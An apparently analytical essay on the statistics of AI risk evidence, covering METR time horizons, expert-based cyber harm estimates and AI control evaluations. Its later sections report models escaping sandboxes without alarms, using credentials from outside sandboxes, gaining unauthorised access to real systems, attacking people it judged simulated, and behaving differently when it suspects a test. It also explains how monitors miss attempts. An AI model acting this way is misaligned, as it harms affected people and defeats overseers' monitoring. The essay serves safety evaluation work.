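The baseline is also uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's definition requires a baseline without significant contributions from AI. If AI was already speeding up research in 2025, current progress would be more than twice as fast as Anthropic's baseline.

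The phrase "would not be surprised" describes a judgement rather than a procedure with known coverage, although Mowshowitz labels the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval. More data of the same kind would not necessarily narrow the range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the range.

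In a separate evaluation published in November, METR (2026) said it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. METR did not give a probability. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 30%, and under the expected-loss rule those figures can lead to opposite decisions.

Surveys of staff are a weak substitute for a test. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR said that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

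### How wide METR's time horizons are

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the human time for a task and h the model's time horizon, the curve is

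probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The slope β determines how quickly this probability falls as tasks get longer. It also determines the 80% horizon, the length of task that the model completes four times out of five. With β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, and with β = 0.5 it is a sixteenth.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR (March 2026) had said that its intervals for time horizons often extended a factor of two in both directions. Around an estimate of 30 hours, such an interval would run from 15 to 60 hours, so a regulator with a threshold of 40 hours could not tell whether the model had crossed it.

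Waiting for a better measurement is also risky. If time horizons double while evaluators collect more data on a model just below the threshold, newer models will probably have crossed the threshold before the results come in.

Adding tasks narrows the intervals. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced the upper bound from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

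*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, carries the uncertainty about human times through to the results. The table shows these effects next to the ones METR listed in March.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on a model's time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two in both directions | METR |
| Shape of the fitted curve | 50% horizon up to 35% lower, 80% horizon up to 100% higher | METR |
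| Random error in human times | Interval 14% wider | ErnestScribbler |
| Systematic error in human times | A factor of 2.3 in either direction | ErnestScribbler |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28% to 47% higher | ErnestScribbler |

Random errors in the human times largely cancel out across tasks, but a systematic error shifts the whole scale. If the people who attempted the tasks were all unusually fast, every model's horizon would be too short. Horizons would still double at nearly the same rate as new models appeared, and ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better evidence about the speed of progress than about whether a particular model has passed a fixed number of hours.

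The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same safety margin in hours can therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

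A test can also be too easy to give any upper bound. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not use them to put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR relied instead on the general trend and some information from Anthropic, and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Under a strict upper-bound rule, a test with that outcome could not establish that the model was below the threshold.

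Joel Becker of METR said in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* that METR was "increasingly nervous" about the figures it was publishing. He said of the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, "I think that's real uncertainty."

### From a capability score to an estimate of harm

A capability threshold is an imperfect proxy for harm, since a model may be good at hacking tasks and still add little to what criminals can already do. In December 2025, researchers led by the nonprofit SaferAI published a method for estimating the harm itself and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. They aim to support statements such as "if a model scores above X, we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion".

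For each scenario, the expected annual loss is the product of four factors:

number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

Expected loss can grow quickly because it is the product of several factors. Suppose 100 groups each launch 10 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 50%, the expected loss rises about fivefold, to $51 million a year.

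The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI, using incident records, published statistics and a review by a cybersecurity expert. They then estimated how the factors would change with AI systems of increasing ability. For a ransomware attack on a small company, they put these questions to a panel of nine experts:

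1. Each expert imagines an AI system whose hardest solvable benchmark task is a particular one. It solves that task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten.
2. For each factor, the expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them.
3. The experts discuss their reasons in a workshop run by experienced forecasters.
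4. Each expert gives a second, final set of estimates.

With ten factors and five benchmark tasks, each expert had to give 50 estimates per round. Because this took a long time, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts for the other eight scenarios.

They combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each quantity's probability distribution depends on the quantities feeding into it. The benchmark score feeds into all the factors. The chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of passing each step, such as getting into the network and running malicious code. This is the same multiplication as in the milestone method, but with experts' estimates instead of test results.

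The final stage is Monte Carlo sampling. In each round, the program picks one expert at random and draws every factor from distributions fitted to that expert's answers. This preserves any tendency an expert has to be optimistic or pessimistic about every factor, which would partly cancel out if each factor came from a different expert.

The network can also take a distribution of benchmark scores as input, which would carry the uncertainty from a 40-task test through to the estimate of harm. The main results instead use a fixed score, either that of the best AI systems of October 2025 or that of a system that can solve every task.

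### How the spread grew with capability

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. It was even higher with a system that could solve every task. The range of possible losses widened with capability in almost every scenario.

This may be because the experts on the panel disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. An expert who starts from a probability of 50% can at most double it, because a probability can't exceed 1, but an estimate of the number of attackers has no such limit.

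The researchers measured how much learning the true value of each factor would change the distribution of losses, and found that all four factors mattered to a similar degree. Better data on one factor would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place. For example, if four independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, their product is uncertain by about a factor of four, assuming that each uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Knowing one factor exactly would reduce this only to about 3.3.

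In the scenarios for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to lower the expected loss. The simulated experts argued that the tools of the time would get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the fall came from the shape of their estimates. For quantities, the method calculates the mean as

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

An overconfident estimate can make AI appear to reduce risk. Suppose the damage per attack without AI is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $27 million, with a mean of $6 million. If a simulated expert estimates that with AI the damage is most likely $3 million, and certainly between $2 million and $4 million, the mean falls to $3 million even though the most likely value has gone up.

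### Do the experts decide the answer?

One objection is that the result depends mainly on opinion. Murray, Quarks and colleagues accept that no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in any of the factors, and their own comparison supports the objection. For ransomware against small companies, they collected estimates from both the human panel and the simulated one. The two panels' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human panel's estimates as with the simulated panel's. The other scenarios rely on simulated experts, so the researchers warn that those results may be too low.

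They reply that the alternatives are worse. A controlled study could compare attackers with and without AI, but it would be expensive, and nobody can run one on state intelligence services attacking real targets. It would also measure only today's systems, while developers and regulators need to plan for later ones. The nuclear industry has long relied on structured expert judgement where data are scarce. The researchers also argue that published numbers let critics say exactly which estimate they reject, which is hard to do with a phrase like "significant risk".

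To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers gave one expert twelve probabilities for a scenario without AI. They had secretly falsified three of these, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is some evidence that review catches large errors in estimates of familiar attacks, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the effect of an AI system that doesn't yet exist.

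Two simplifications probably make the estimates too low. The experts describe their uncertainty about average damage, which tends to leave out rare, enormous losses. More criminals will also probably attempt an attack as its chance of success rises, and the method doesn't model this.

The reply is a convincing argument for using the method to decide which defences to strengthen or which experiments to run. It is a much weaker argument for using the totals to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because changing the panel can change the result tenfold. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

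### Certifying a failure rate against a legal limit

Levy and Perl's 2026 proposal uses measurements where the SaferAI method uses opinion. A regulator first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies, and has to publish this limit before the test. The developer then tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is at or below the limit. This is the upper-bound rule, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. After any material update, the developer has to test again against the same limit.

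In their example of an automatic braking system, the regulator divides the limit among several causes of failure, weighting each by how often it occurs. Suppose the limit is one failure in a billion hours, glare is present 10% of the time, scratches on the lens 1% of the time, and electronic noise always. The regulator could allow a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ in glare, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with scratches and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ from noise, because

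0.1 × 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 3 × 10⁻⁸ + 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻⁹

The developer would then know which condition to work on if the system failed the test.

The measurements also assume that a normal distribution fits the network's scores for wrong answers. For each image, the tool applies many small random disturbances and records the highest such score each time. It fits a normal curve to these scores, rescaling them if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win. When researchers tested language models with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for normality. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values in a case small enough to count exhaustively. An error of that size is acceptable for a failure rate of 5%, but it is 1.7 million times the limit of one in a billion. Estimating a rate that low depends on the extreme tail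 of the curve, where a slightly wrong shape matters most. The proposal combines the images using Hoeffding's bound, which doesn't correct errors in the estimates for individual images.

Levy and Perl present the braking example as a proof of concept and leave certifying a deployed system to future work. Their method covers only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks, so it could not certify that a model is safe from misuse. Regulators could still apply the same division of labour to capability thresholds by publishing the threshold, the required confidence and the minimum standard of elicitation before a developer tests a model.

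## Reading the miss rates measured in AI control evaluations

A developer who can't show that a model is below a capability threshold has to rely on safeguards. Control evaluations measure how often those safeguards, usually monitors, miss harmful attempts. This miss rate is easy to mistake for the chance of harm.

### From a miss rate to a chance of harm

The chance that a task ends in harm through a missed attempt is the product of three factors:

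chance of an attempt × chance that the monitor misses an attempt × chance that a missed attempt causes harm

Suppose an agent attempts harm in 1 task out of 10,000, the monitor misses 3% of attempts, and half of the missed attempts cause harm. The chance of harm is then 0.0000015 per task. Over a million tasks, the expected number of harmful events is 1.5, and the chance of at least one is 78%.

A control evaluation measures only the miss rate, because the testers supply the attempts. A result of 3% therefore means that if the agent attempts harm, the monitor misses it 3% of the time. An analyst can turn this into an unconditional probability of harm by assuming that the agent attempts harm in every task and that every miss causes harm. The probability is then 3% per task, which is 20,000 times the figure above. These assumptions require no evidence about the agent's intentions, but they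 support only claims about short exposures, because the chance of at least one miss over 100 tasks would be 95%.

Srivastava requires separate evidence for each factor. Suppose the agent makes no harmful attempt in 3,000 ordinary tasks, and the monitor misses 3 of 100 attempts in a control evaluation. The analyst can then be 95% confident that both the attempt rate is below 0.12% and the miss rate is below 8.5%, which puts the chance of a missed attempt below about 1 in 9,500 per task. This bound is so low mainly because of the 3,000 ordinary tasks. If the agent behaved well in them only because it recognised a test, they don't limit the attempt rate, and the analyst can only conclude that the chance of a missed attempt is below 8.5% per task.

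The product also omits attempts that the monitor flags too late. Srivastava counts a monitor as adequate only if someone can act on the alarm before the damage exceeds the tolerable level. If 1% of flagged attempts still cause harm, the chance of harm per attempt in the example rises from 1.5% to about 2.5%.

### Three misses in a hundred

For 3 misses in 100 attempts, the exact 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. The uncertainty grows quickly when a harm requires several missed attempts in a row. The table gives the chance that the monitor misses three attempts in a row.

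| Miss rate | If misses are independent | If misses share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (lower end) | 0.0000002 | 0.6% |
| 3% (point estimate) | 0.00003 | 3% |
| 8.5% (upper end) | 0.0006 | 8.5% |

Even if the misses are independent, the chance that the monitor misses all three attempts is about 20 times as high at the upper end of the interval as at the point estimate. If the misses share a cause, as misses by separate safeguards often do, a monitor that misses the first attempt also misses the other two, and the chance may be as high as 8.5%. The 100 single attempts can't show which column applies.

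A Bayesian analyst with a uniform prior would put the chance of three misses in a row at 0.00011, assuming that misses are independent given the miss rate. This is four times the figure from the point estimate, because the analyst averages the cube of the miss rate over its possible values, and cubing makes the high values contribute far more to the average.

The testers could instead run attempts in groups of three and count the groups in which the monitor misses all three. They then don't have to assume that misses within a group are independent, but they would need about 3,000 groups with no triple miss to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a triple miss is below 0.1%.

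### Choosing the alarm threshold on the test data

Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. With a lower threshold, a monitor misses fewer attempts but raises more false alarms.

Suppose the testers sort the scores of their 100 attempts and set the threshold at the fourth-lowest. The monitor then misses three of the attempts, but only because the testers chose the threshold to produce that result. On average, 4 in 101 new attempts will score below the fourth-lowest of 100, so the expected miss rate is about 4%. Similarly, a threshold at the lowest score gives a measured miss rate of zero and an expected miss rate of about 1%.

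The upper end of 8.5% still holds if the testers decided beforehand to accept three misses, but it may not if they saw all the scores first and then picked the threshold with the most attractive result. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a bound that holds for every threshold at once. This bound has the same margin as Hoeffding's and raises the upper end to 16.6%.

Testers can make larger errors if they tune other settings on the same attempts. Suppose ten versions of a monitor each have a true miss rate of 5%, and their misses are independent. If each version is tested on 100 attempts, its 95% upper bound falls below 5% only when it misses at most one attempt. This happens 3.7% of the time for any one version. If the testers try all ten and report the best result, they publish a bound below the true miss rate 31% of the time.

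Testers can remove the problem with a separate test set. They choose the threshold and every other setting on one set of attempts, fix them, and then count misses on attempts they didn't use to make those choices. The count again follows a binomial distribution, so the exact interval applies. With 4 misses in 100 new attempts, it runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. If the testers have only 100 attempts in total and keep half for the final test, 2 misses in 50 give an interval from 0.5% to 13.7%. The final set also has to contain different tasks, since reworded copies of the first set would share its peculiarities.

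The testers don't need a second set of attempts if they choose the threshold from harmless traffic alone, for example so that 1% of ordinary actions raise an alarm, because the attempts then have no influence on the threshold. They do need new harmless traffic to measure the false alarm rate.

### The highest miss rate over several test designs

The measured miss rate also depends on how the testers produce the attempts. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, kept the scenario and tasks fixed and varied only the method of producing attempts. For a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used, the measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.0%. More attempts from any one method would have narrowed the interval around that method's miss rate without revealing the rates for the other methods.

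The worst case is the highest miss rate over all possible designs, including those nobody has tried. The true rate for any tested design is a lower bound on the worst case, which may be much higher, so even the highest measured rate may understate it. Testing more designs doesn't give an upper bound without an argument that the remaining designs are no worse.

The highest measured rate isn't a reliable lower bound either, because picking the maximum favours designs that produced many misses by chance. If ten designs all have a true miss rate of 3% and the testers run 100 attempts with each, the highest of the ten measured rates will average 5.8%.

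The Bonferroni correction accounts for picking the worst design after seeing the results. Suppose the worst of ten designs produces 23 misses in 100 attempts. A one-sided 95% lower bound that ignores the other nine designs is about 16%. Splitting the 5% allowance for error across all ten designs lowers the bound to about 13%, and the testers can say with 95% confidence that the worst-case miss rate is at least that high. Alternatively, they could rerun the worst design on new attempts and use only the new result, which needs no correction.

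A lower bound on the worst-case miss rate can show that a monitor is too weak, but not that it is strong enough. It also doesn't give the miss rate in deployment, where a system may behave less dangerously than in the worst test. Griffin and colleagues argue that using a measured miss rate as evidence about deployment requires separately justifying the test attempts, which they regard as an open problem.

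### What published rates are rates of

凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which AISI had models try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so unflagged escapes made up 0.36 × 0.45, or about 16%, of all runs. An earlier model that never refused and escaped unflagged in 15% of attempts would have almost the same rate per run.

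The 45% is a lower bound on the miss rate among successful escapes, because attempts that failed without raising an alarm reduce the figure. The researchers asked the model to attempt escapes, so the 36% of runs without a refusal is not the rate at which it would attempt them in ordinary use. 凤凰网 adds that the model was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations.

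Miss rates also go out of date. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Some published figures measure the attempt rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI test. The exact 95% interval is 10% to 36%, assuming the runs are independent. It applies only to that test, in which the model had internet access and no cyber safeguards.

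A very large search can still provide little evidence about the miss rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The miss rate can be estimated only from those four known incidents, and zero misses in four gives a 95% upper bound of 53%. At a miss rate of 50%, four detected incidents would suggest about four undetected ones. The bound also assumes that the known incidents were typical. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, and earlier searches had already found them, so they may have been easier to find than others.

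### Comparing two models in a weakened sandbox

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

The number of scenarios needed to tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart is roughly

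n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for each model. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For 3.1% and 3.3%, n is about 120,000. A fuller version of the formula, which is better for large differences, gives only about 20 scenarios for 3.1% and 39%. The improvement since Mythos 5 is therefore beyond doubt, while the ranking of the two newer models is not.

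The figures appear to come from Siren, a test described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives agents routine tasks and places something useful outside the sandbox. It has more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). If each model were tested on 1,700 independent scenarios, the 95% interval for the difference between the two models would run from 1.4 points in favour of Mythos 5.2 to 1.0 point in favour of Opus 5.5.

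The scenarios use only 26 weakened sandboxes, and results from the same sandbox may be correlated. With a correlation of just 0.05, 1,700 scenarios would provide about as much information as 400 independent ones. Running both models on the same scenarios can make the comparison more precise. If the two models behaved differently in only 2% of scenarios, about 39,000 scenarios would be enough to detect the difference.

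The definition of an attempt matters far more than a gap of 0.2 points. 杨 lists three measures: reaching outside the sandbox, using something found there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used something without reasonable authorisation in only 0.6% to 1.6%. An analyst who multiplies one of these rates by a monitor's miss rate needs to check that both rates use the same definition of an attempt.

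Deployment settings change the attempt rate too. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. 杨 reports that, with several measures combined, the rate of unauthorised use was 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. If each model faced 1,700 independent scenarios, an observed rate of 0% would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.18%, so these results do not show that the five models have lower true rates than Mythos 5.

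### When the model recognises the test

A miss rate measured in a test may not apply in deployment if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model makes no harmful attempt in 1,000 test runs but suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the analyst can use all 1,000 runs, and the usual 95% upper bound on its attempt rate is 0.3%. If it does, only the other 40 runs show how the model behaves without suspicion, and no attempts in 40 runs give an upper bound of 7.2%. The 96% suspicion rate alone isn't enough to determine which bound is right, because a model can suspect a test without acting on that suspicion.

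The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure closer to the question. A judge linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour.

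A model that expects evaluators to be watching may behave better than it would in use, making the measured attempt rate too low, but a model that thinks nothing around it is real may behave worse, making it too high. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the AISI incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

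Comparing runs in which the model does and doesn't suspect a test won't isolate the effect of suspicion, because the scenarios that look artificial may also be the most tempting. Evaluators could instead take the same scenario and randomly vary how realistic it looks. If the model still suspects a test 96% of the time, they will need about 7,500 runs to get 300 in which it doesn't.

If we assume that the agent always attempts harm, we don't need to estimate how often it does. The measured miss rate can still be wrong if the model produces the test attempts, because its attempts may be weaker when the task looks like a test. The monitor would then miss a smaller share of attempts in the evaluation than in deployment.
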